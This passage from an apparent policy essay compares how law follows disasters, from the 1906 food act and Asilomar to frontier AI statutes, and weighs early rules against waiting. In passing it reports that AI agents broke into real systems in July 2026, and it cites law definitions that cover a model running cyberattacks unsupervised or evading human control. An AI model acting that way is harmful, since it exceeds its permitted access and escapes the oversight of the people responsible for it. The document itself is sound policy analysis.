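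Something similar happened in 1962. The thalidomide disaster in Europe led Congress to pass a set of drug amendments that was already pending.

### The 1906 Act: reformers, rivals and an ambitious agency

If the people who have already drafted a law decide what it contains, their motives matter. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2006) tested three explanations of the 1906 Act: that it served the public, who could not tell what was in processed food; that it served producers who wanted to hurt their competitors; and that it served officials who wanted a bigger agency and journalists who wanted readers.

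Producers had been fighting over food bills since at least 1890. Farmers who sold lard wanted rules against cheaper lard mixed with cottonseed oil. A bill passed the Senate in 1892, but the cottonseed producers' allies blocked it in the House. Makers of two kinds of baking powder each claimed the other's product was dangerous. Makers of straight whiskey wanted to force makers of cheaper blended whiskey to disclose their ingredients on labels. Large food companies mostly wanted one federal law in place of many state laws.

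The officials had an able leader in Harvey Wiley, head of the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's predecessor. He fed preservatives to department employees, whom the public nicknamed the "poison squad", and spoke at women's clubs. He stood to administer the new law if it passed. In the autumn of 1905, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams published a series in *Collier's* about the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Wiley worked closely with him, and the bureau supplied campaigners with chemical analyses.

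Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes, from before and after the articles. In March 1903, 32 per cent of senators voted to take up a bill very similar to the eventual Act. In February 1906, 71 per cent voted for the Act itself. They then estimated how the interests in a senator's state affected his vote, allowing for his party and ideology.

| Interest in the senator's state | Effect on his vote, 1903 | Effect on his vote, 1906 |
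|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine makers | Against | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey makers | Against | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey makers | For | For |
| Doctors | No clear effect | For, but weakly |
| Women's temperance movement | No clear effect | For |

The straight whiskey makers' support is good evidence of rivalry between producers. The temperance movement, which Law and Libecap use to represent reformers and consumers, made a difference only after the articles appeared. Law and Libecap conclude that all three explanations are partly right but do not say how much each contributed. The evidence about officials comes mainly from the history, because the estimates include no measure of Wiley's influence. The two votes were on different questions, and by 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt was pressing Republicans to support the law, so the articles may not explain the whole change.

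No single disaster set off the 1906 Act. There was little evidence that processed food had poisoned large numbers of people, and doctors disagreed about whether preservatives were harmful. Good reporting on a diffuse harm was enough to break the stalemate because a draft law and a coalition already existed. But the person who breaks a stalemate may not control the result. Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* mainly to expose the working conditions of immigrants in Chicago's meat-packing plants. Congress, which had passed a meat inspection law in 1891, responded with a stronger one.

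The groups that had pushed for the 1906 Act did not get what they expected from it either. Wiley tried to enforce it in ways that favoured straight whiskey, but he resigned, and his successors did not share that preference. Food improved somewhat, largely because the bureau gave manufacturers technical advice. The Act did not effectively control patent medicines, which had angered the public most, because a 1912 amendment required the government to prove fraud. The drafters of 1933 were partly trying to fix that failure.

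### Drafting AI agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw the lesson from this kind of history that if a crisis breaks the present deadlock over international AI rules, countries that have prepared will impose rules on those that have not. Their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, traces the deadlock partly to the two leading powers. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own companies by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models.

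Chatham House therefore proposes "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments would draft now and adopt when a crisis makes them acceptable. The proposal requires states to settle the core of each agreement beforehand, including the main obligations and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. Each agreement must consist of separate parts that governments can select and adjust to fit the crisis, and governments must be ready to use existing bodies to enforce it. The proposal also includes "red lines", agreed levels of unacceptable risk that would trigger set procedures if crossed. Institutions such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty.

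The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that had replaced CFCs in many products. According to Chatham House, a full American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations let countries try out ideas without committing themselves.

The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can wait for years and still be useful, but it is a weak precedent for AI. No sudden disaster prompted its adoption. It extended a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, with working institutions and almost thirty years of practice, and AI has no such treaty. Chatham House describes the amendment as protecting the ozone layer, although governments wanted to restrict HFCs mainly because they warm the climate.

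Chatham House wants governments to agree on the core of a draft and leave enforcement and sovereignty for later, but those are the questions that divide the United States and China. In the oil-spill dispute, Congress had plenty of drafts and still could not agree whether federal law should override state law. A draft that leaves out the main disagreement saves some time in a crisis, but negotiators then face the same disagreement under more pressure.

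Technical work might remove some of the obstacles to an international agreement to slow AI development. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, suggests that countries outside the race between the US and China could develop the technology to verify such an agreement. If inspectors could check compliance without seeing a company's models, China would have less reason to refuse. The national AI bills that legislators drafted before AI agents broke into real systems in July 2026 were easier to prepare, because a national law doesn't need a rival state's consent.

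### Whoever has a text ready

If the contents of a law depend on who has prepared for the disaster, industry has an advantage, because it can pay lawyers to draft bills for as long as it takes. In the 1930s, one rival to Copeland's bill came from a committee of the drug trade, and another from the counsel for the leading patent medicine makers. If Congress had passed one of those bills before the elixir killed people, the companies could have pointed to the new law and asked for time to let it work.

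Governments that want more power over their citizens can also prepare laws in advance. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that law enforcement officials had sought for years. *History of Federal Regulation* describes the same danger in drug law, where a shocking event repeatedly "unleashes new governmental powers". socialcyber.co's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), notes from an executive workshop, warns that crisis conditions can weaken accountability and lead to worse decisions. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that would take effect automatically under set conditions, with courts and strict transparency rules to limit them.

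Chatham House also does not say in its paper whether the drafts adopted should come from people who want to prevent a catastrophe or from people who want rules that protect national industries or speed up AI development.

The usual reply is that industry's lawyers will write drafts even if others refuse to, and a legislature with no alternative is more likely to adopt them. Preparing a draft in public also gives critics time to find its flaws. At hearings in 1935, Chapman questioned the drug companies' witnesses about the records of their own products, which he could hardly have done in the week after a disaster. The 1906 Act offers some reassurance too, because the whiskey makers who helped pass it could not control how officials later enforced it.

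The reply is partly persuasive, but the 1938 Act suggests that it gives too much credit to long preparation. Five years of public argument let opponents weaken the seizure rules and take control of advertising away from the FDA. Congress added the rule on testing new drugs in a few months, without a comparable fight, and Ballentine credits it with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and Britain. The rule was short and dealt directly with the cause of recent, widely reported deaths, so opponents had little to bargain over. No bill had proposed it before the deaths, so nobody knows whether Congress would have rejected it earlier.

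## Whether institutions can and should act before harm

Congress did not require drug companies to show that new medicines were safe until Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about a hundred people. People who hold the fifth view think institutions can act on a warning alone, before anyone dies, and that those that wait have chosen to. Even if they are right, waiting may sometimes be the better choice, because a rule written before anyone understands a danger can cost a lot and still fail to prevent it.

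### Recombinant DNA: precautions without an accident

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He worked with SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg stopped the experiment because he could not rule out a danger to his staff.

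Other researchers continued, and by the summer of 1973 they had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In July 1974, Berg and a small committee published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous. No law required this, but every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

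In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with several lawyers and sixteen journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. Most agreed that research should resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Riskier work also needed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists wanted some experiments, such as those with genes for toxins, postponed altogether. They wrote that the standards should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more about the risks.

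In the summer of 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research that banned six kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to levels of containment. For some of these, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw the money, so the guidelines had more force than a voluntary commitment, but they did not bind everyone. In 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills on the subject, including one to create a national commission that could license and inspect laboratories, but none became law.

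Meanwhile, researchers tested the feared dangers. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, all of which died within days. Researchers also periodically checked the stools of 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the bacteria. The NIH paid for a deliberate attempt to create a dangerous organism, in which researchers put a virus's DNA into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone. A few critics objected that even this one was a new route for disease. Most scientists found the results reassuring, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. By the spring of 1982, it no longer prohibited any class of experiment.

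*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five risky technologies, attributes this success mainly to the nature of the risk. Scientists could contain an accident, and they could test their fears in a laboratory, which nobody can do with a full-scale reactor meltdown. Critics instead argued that scientists played down their disagreements once Congress threatened to regulate them. The NIH also both funded and policed the research. Self-interest probably helped end the dispute, but it can't explain why the scientists started it.

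The timing also helped, because no industry yet depended on selling the results. There was already commercial interest, and Stanford filed a patent application on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. But a researcher who postponed an experiment lost only some months of work, whereas Ethyl would have lost its main product by giving up leaded petrol.

Recombinant DNA is good evidence that institutions can act before harm. The danger turned out to be small, so nobody can say how much harm the precautions prevented, and the case isn't evidence that early action averted a disaster.

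### The atomic control plan of 1946

Governments had much stronger grounds for acting on atomic weapons. American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so the damage such weapons could do was already known. Governments could still prevent an arms race, and for about a year they discussed a plan to do so.

The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, describes how advisers led by David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own or manage the facilities and materials needed to make a bomb. They preferred this to relying on inspectors because the authority would employ its own scientists and develop atomic energy itself. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, endorsed their report in March 1946.

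Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June with one major change. The original report had avoided mentioning punishment so it would not offend the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, and said that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, published that month, reports that the audience warmly approved of his speech, but that delegates complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

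Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The United States, which alone had the bomb and was rapidly bringing its soldiers home from Europe, refused to disarm without controls in place. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

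A more tactful version would probably have failed as well. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on cables from his files, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection in November 1946. But it concludes that he and his foreign minister mainly wanted a reasonable-sounding alternative that they could use to criticise the Americans. Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He was speaking some forty years later, but his account is consistent with what the Soviet Union did.

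This failure is hard to explain under several of the rival views. A visible catastrophe had just happened, specialists had prepared a text, and the United Nations had a commission whose only purpose was to discuss it. But each side would have had to give up what it considered its best protection before it could trust the other. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet Union only had to promise to warn its neighbours and cooperate in emergencies, which did not weaken its defences.

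### Early caution and later correction

Most regulation falls between a successful pause and a failed treaty. Officials know something about a danger but not enough. Morone and Woodhouse wanted to explain why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States by the late 1980s, despite many warnings. They expected to find incompetence or luck but found what they call a "surprisingly intelligent process".

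In their account, regulators first limit the damage a mistake could do, choosing the stricter precaution when in doubt. Once those limits are in place, they let people use the technology. They test the most worrying risks, watch for accidents, and then tighten or loosen the rules accordingly. The NIH guidelines come closest to following all these steps.

Pesticides met with much less caution early on. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears, some of which carried more than twenty times the arsenic level accepted in world trade. British newspapers campaigned against American fruit in 1925 and 1926 after a family fell ill, and Britain threatened an embargo. Growers learned to wash their fruit and wait longer between spraying and harvest. But persuasive evidence against DDT, a later pesticide, took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Officials eventually added testing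 of new chemicals before sale.

Nuclear regulators could not wait for mistakes on that scale. They first required a containment building that could hold in the radiation from the worst accident they thought credible. Reactors grew larger, and after 1966 regulators no longer assumed that the building would hold, so they relied more on backup cooling systems to keep a fault from becoming a meltdown. They later learned of further errors from the accident at Three Mile Island, which did bearable harm.

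Morone and Woodhouse think plain trial and error works when errors do limited damage and people can soon discover them and tell what caused them. It works poorly for nuclear waste because a leak might not show for centuries. They suggest that when speed matters more than money, officials can try several approaches at once, as the wartime atomic bomb project did with methods of enriching uranium.

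Their optimism depends on what counts as a catastrophe. They set out to study threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and they accept estimates that pollution and chemicals at work and in consumer products caused 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths. More than 450,000 Americans died of cancer each year in the mid-1980s, so even the lower figure means about 18,000 deaths a year. They argue that much of this came from asbestos, mining, welding and similar work, and little from the synthetic chemicals people feared. But those deaths count as harm whichever source caused them, and the system they describe had been much better at preventing sudden disasters than diffuse harm.

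They also found that no country was doing more than research on global warming. Governments adopted early precautions for laboratories, where they cost little, but not for global warming, where they would have been expensive for economies that ran on coal and oil.

### AI laws before the incidents of July 2026

Legislators began writing AI laws well before AI agents broke into real systems in July 2026. A few American states aimed theirs at the most advanced models, called "frontier" models, which these laws identify by the amount of computation used to train them. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

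California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that exceeded that threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Opponents said the cost would burden small companies and discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to use and modify. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because smaller, specialised models that it did not cover might be just as dangerous.

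The bill would also have become outdated quickly. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, projected that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and only $31 million by 2029. The bill would therefore have required safeguards for such a model in 2024 but not for an equally capable one in 2029.

In September 2025 California enacted a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois later adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than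 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evading human control.

New York's RAISE Act took longer to finalize. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law and reduced the number of developers with the heaviest duties by defining them by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

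Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, days before the break-ins. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, calls the law's requirement for independent audits the first in any American state AI law. Each year, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents must examine whether a large developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

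The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more than frontier models. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and education. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards for complying were not ready.

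| Law | Main duties | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Risk assessment, audits and a full shutdown capability | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses; duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Partly in force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
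| New York RAISE Act | Similar framework and reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar framework and reports, protection for whistleblowers, annual independent audits | Starts on 1 January 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 |

None of these laws followed a catastrophe of the kind it describes, so they are the clearest sign that legislatures can pass binding statutes about a harm that has not happened. But the American laws that survived mostly regulate disclosure. For example, a developer's framework has to cover risk thresholds, but the developer chooses them. The laws let a state attorney general enforce a company's voluntary promises, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and Illinois.

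Industry support suggests the same. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Its competitor Anthropic says it was the first AI laboratory to support that law. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the state requires one, and it gains if rivals have to do the same. The audits could still matter more than the other duties, because someone outside the company, rather than an employee, will check whether it has kept its promises.

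### Collingridge's dilemma and the Red Flag laws

The veto and the delays might have been sensible if legislators knew too little to write good rules. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time people know, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol followed this pattern. In 1922 it would have been cheap to drop, but the only evidence against it was a few scientists' predictions. By the time the evidence was good, refineries and engines depended on lead.

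Because governments will make mistakes whether or not they act early, Collingridge wanted them to favour technologies and decisions that they could correct later, and to keep alternatives available. He did not conclude that they should always act early.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the "Red Flag" laws, was an early rule that proved costly. Steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons had begun to use roads built for horses, and some had been in fatal accidents. Parliament limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required each to have a crew of at least three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Railway companies and the carriage trade, which feared the competition, had lobbied for strict limits.

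The danger was real, but the rules suited only the heavy engines of 1865. When inventors later built petrol-driven cars that weighed about a ton, the law treated them the same way. Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement or raise the speed limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896.

Some historians blame the Act for Britain's late start in making cars, but they may overstate its effect. Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany in 1886, so the law held back cars like his for about ten of its thirty-one years, and French and German manufacturers had other advantages. Still, the law gave British inventors little reason to build a fast, light vehicle that might have addressed the safety worries better. SB 1047's cost threshold had the opposite fault, because technical progress would gradually have exempted the models it was meant to cover. The first steamboat act was so vague that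 inspectors could hardly apply it.

### Learning by error, and laws that expire

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against forbidding a new technology until its makers can show it is safe. He reasoned that nobody can show a technology is safe without trying it, so the rule prevents the trials that would reveal its dangers. The rule also harms people whom nobody counts, such as patients who die of a disease while a useful drug awaits approval. Wildavsky thought societies become safer mainly by growing richer and more knowledgeable, because wealth and knowledge, unlike precautions against specific dangers, also help against dangers nobody foresaw.

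He accepted precautions against well-understood dangers but objected to officials guarding against everything they can imagine. Morone and Woodhouse cite his advice that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should demand fewer changes to existing reactors, because the important changes were getting lost among the rest.

Wildavsky's case is weak because it relies on people surviving and recognising their errors. Neither condition held for asbestos workers, who died decades after exposure. Wildavsky could answer that a ban in 1900 would have rested on very little evidence, but even a modest early precaution, such as recording who fell ill, would have revealed the danger sooner.

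Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, accepts that legislators will act after a crisis and asks how to limit the damage from hasty laws. She argues in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators act before they understand what went wrong and often adopt existing proposals. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 within weeks of WorldCom's disclosure. Romano reads the research as offering little evidence that several of the act's requirements would work. American statutes are hard to repeal, so mistakes can last for decades. She therefore wants crisis laws in finance to expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them. She also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions as they learn more.

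Coffee, whose account of fading attention supports the catastrophe view, wrote partly in reply to critics like Romano. If he is right that the financial industry blocks reform before a crash and weakens it afterwards, an expiry date would make reform easier to weaken. The industry has to persuade Congress to repeal an ordinary statute, but it could end a temporary one just by blocking its renewal, and it is good at blocking legislation. Opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act began trying to weaken it while regulators were still writing its rules, and a fixed expiry date would have given them another chance.

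But expiry dates do not always weaken a law. Congress put them on sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers and made fourteen of those permanent in 2006. The security agencies that used the powers were at least as well organised as the civil liberties groups that opposed them. Romano's proposal therefore favours whichever side is better organised when the law comes up for renewal, and in finance that is usually the industry.

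The NIH guidelines avoided part of this problem. Restrictions stayed in place until tests justified relaxing them, so nobody could end them by delaying a vote. The agency could also revise them without asking Congress. Coffee would still worry about who controlled the agency, but a scheduled review answers much of Romano's objection if the rule stays in force until the review is complete.

### A worked example

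Much depends on whether a warning comes first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000. With no rule, the expected cost is 50.

An early rule costs 20 and halves the chance of disaster to 2.5 per cent, so the expected cost is 20 + 25 = 45. A rule written after a small warning works better because officials know what to fix. It costs 10 and cuts the chance by 80 per cent, to 1 per cent, so the expected cost is 10 + 10 = 20. But the government writes this rule only if a warning comes before the disaster, and the probability of that is *q*. Otherwise it does nothing and the expected cost stays at 50. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 30*q*, which is less than 45 if *q* is greater than about 0.17.

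If the disaster would cost 10,000, the same steps give 270 for acting early and 500 − 390*q* for waiting.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | 45 | 270 |
| Wait, and a warning comes | 20 | 110 |
| Wait, and no warning comes | 50 | 500 |
| Waiting is cheaper if *q* exceeds | 0.17 | 0.59 |

A 20% chance of a warning is enough to justify waiting with the smaller loss, but the chance has to be above 50% with the larger one. Increasing the loss further makes little difference, because in this example the required chance never rises above 62.5%. The later rule is so much better than the early one that waiting is worthwhile for a loss of any size if a warning is likely enough.

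That result depends on the generous assumptions that the warning itself does no harm, that officials recognise it, and that they always pass the better rule in time. After Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed in 1998, officials did not pass such a rule in time. The example also depends on knowing the probabilities, which are seldom known for a new technology, and the chance of a warning before a large AI disaster may never be known.

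Irreversible harm further weakens the case for waiting. Comparing average costs makes sense for a government that can absorb a loss, learn from it and do better next time, but much less sense if the disaster leaves nobody able to recover. The harm may also become partly irreversible before the disaster, as when a developer publishes a model that others can copy and nobody can recall. If the later rule can therefore only halve the chance of disaster, like the early one, and the loss is 10,000, waiting is better only if *q* exceeds about 0.96.

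Following Morone and Woodhouse, a government could combine early and late action. It could adopt the early rule for 20 and, if a warning came, spend another 10 to improve it, reducing the chance of disaster to 1 per cent. With a loss of 10,000 and the original assumptions, the expected cost would be 270 − 140*q*, and waiting alone would cost less only if *q* exceeded 0.92. With a loss of 1,000, waiting alone would cost less once *q* passed 0.2. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the combined approach, because an early rule that makes disaster less likely may also prevent some of the small accidents that would have given the warning.

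## What decides the pattern: the evidence compared

The case for waiting assumes that governments act on warnings. Histories of famous accidents can't show whether they usually do, because people mostly write about accidents that changed something. A few researchers have instead checked whether policy changes after disasters across large numbers of votes, countries or states, and they found much weaker effects than the histories suggest.

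### Fifteen votes after five disasters

Matthew Kahn tested the idea on the US Congress in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*. He used 380 votes held in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, had picked these votes as important and specified the environmental side of each. Fifteen of them came soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez spill and dealt with the same kind of danger. Kahn compared each member's votes on those fifteen with that member's other environmental votes in the same year, so the member's general views could not explain any difference.

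Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the fifteen votes than on the others. They missed 9.8 per cent of votes on average, and their absence rate was 2.1 points higher on the fifteen. Kahn suggests that some opponents of stricter rules preferred not to vote against them while the public was watching.

Kahn's evidence that the disasters brought bolder measures to the floor comes from the 225 votes for which he knew the sponsor. Sponsors of disaster-related measures took the environmental side in 72.7 per cent of their votes over the whole period, compared with 56.9 per cent for other sponsors. Because there were so few disaster-related measures, that gap falls just short of statistical significance. But when Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the fall in support in these votes shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7, which could easily be chance.

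The five disasters had different effects. House members were 15.1 points more likely to take the environmental side on votes tied to Love Canal and 27 points less likely on votes tied to Chernobyl. Kahn also reports more support after Bhopal, but that came from Democrats, who were 6.5 points more likely to take the environmental side. Republicans were 16.1 points less likely to do so, so the effect on the House as a whole can't have been large.

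Two House votes on nuclear liability allow a rough comparison of members' positions before and after major accidents. In 1975 the House voted on removing the $560 million limit on what the industry would pay after an accident. In 1987, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, it voted on raising the limit. Of the 129 members Kahn could follow across both votes, 25 supported the first proposal but opposed the second, and only five did the reverse. Some members may have switched because the proposals differed.

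Campaign donations also mattered. By Kahn's estimate, a member who took no money from corporations was 5.7 percentage points more likely to take the environmental side on a disaster-related vote than on other votes. Each ten-point increase in the corporate share of a member's donations lowered that likelihood by 7.5 points. Disasters seem to have divided the House further on environmental votes.

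The study probably understates the effect of disasters, because the League's list mostly leaves out near-unanimous votes. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training nuclear inspectors, but Kahn's data exclude that vote. The method also can't show whether Congress would have voted on a subject without the disaster. Congressional hearings on oil spills, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste rose sharply in the years of the disasters, so at least some of the effect came before any vote.

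The attention did not last. Kahn counted *New York Times* articles about the disasters month by month and found that the number fell to about zero after three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, and three times in 1987 and 1988.

### Eighty-five countries and fifty states

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, looked for the same effect across 85 countries. In 2005, governments adopted a voluntary UN plan for reducing damage from earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards. They scored their own progress on 22 activities about every two years, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers measured how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

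They then measured how bad the country's disasters had been in the first period, counting events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's long-term average, using a database of 10,976 events since 1970, because a flood that would shock one country may be routine in another. If disasters cause reform, countries with an unusually bad few years should have improved the most.

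Countries whose disaster losses were further above their long-term averages did not report greater improvement. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, and remained so after the researchers allowed for income, type of hazard and starting score. Japan and Chile both suffered losses far above their averages, Japan's including the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima plant. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all the countries, while Japan reported none. Swaziland reported the largest, although disasters there had affected fewer people than usual.

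The scores are a poor measure of regulation. Officials scored their own governments' work, and Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores in detail for only two countries, though no money depended on them, which reduces the temptation to exaggerate. A score for "progress" also doesn't distinguish a binding building code from an information campaign. All 85 countries had at least one disaster in the first period, so there was no disaster-free group for comparison. Floods have no manufacturer, so the result may not apply to drugs or reactors. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the general claim that worse disasters lead to more reform.

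Mass shootings in America have led to more gun legislation, but the party in power decided which kind, and the law sometimes changed in an unexpected direction. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compared American states between 1990 and 2014. Legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled. The study found no significant rise anywhere in laws that tightened them. Gun owners' groups and their allies argued after the shootings that more people should be able to defend themselves.

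### The disasters nobody writes about

Selection bias explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the long list of laws that followed disasters. People write books about accidents that led to famous laws and mark their anniversaries, but accidents that led to nothing are left out of the histories. Someone who learns about regulation from those histories will overestimate how often disasters cause it.

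Suppose a country has 40 serious accidents in a generation, and strict laws follow eight of them. Historians write about those eight and about four of the others. Someone who reads all twelve histories will see a law follow two-thirds of the accidents, though the true share is a fifth. To judge whether the accidents led to the laws, we also need to know how often similar laws pass in periods without an accident. If they pass in a fifth of those periods too, this comparison gives no evidence that the accidents made a difference.

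Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, that they chose crises typically followed by some regulatory change (oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes) because they wanted to know how that change happened. They name mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change, and the American programme of 1990 against acid rain as an example of regulation without a crisis. The gun study complicates the example of mass shootings, because it found that the laws did change but became looser.

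Where people live also affects which disasters they forget. Kahn cites a 1986 chemical spill at Basel, which killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine, as an accident that got little coverage. In Europe it was major news, and the following year the countries along the Rhine agreed on a joint programme to clean up the river.

### Sixteen cases side by side

Large samples don't record who opposed a rule or whether a draft was waiting, so the detailed cases are still useful for comparing explanations. The table lists the quickest response first. The lag runs from the event to the first binding rule, or from the first credible warning where the harm was slow or had not happened. A dash under "rivalry" means one country could act alone. Several entries are judgements that others might reasonably make differently.

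| Case and start date | Size of harm | Traceable cause | Identifiable victims | Standing regulator | Remedy ready | Industry's stance | Rivalry between states | Lag | Level of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Clay fire, 1852 | At least 70 dead | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Against | – | 33 days | Statute |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Over 20,000 trades cancelled | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For | – | 35 days | Agency rule |
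| Chernobyl, 1986 | Over 30 early deaths, fallout across Europe | Yes | Partly | International agency | Partly | Minor role | Strong | 5 months | Treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Cooperative | – | Under 8 months | Agency halt on permits |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 dead | Yes | Yes | Yes, with weak powers | Partly | Divided | – | 8½ months | Statute |
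| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limited powers | Yes | Divided | – | 17 months | Statute |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Over $2 trillion | Partly | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Partly | Against | Weak | 22 months | Statute |
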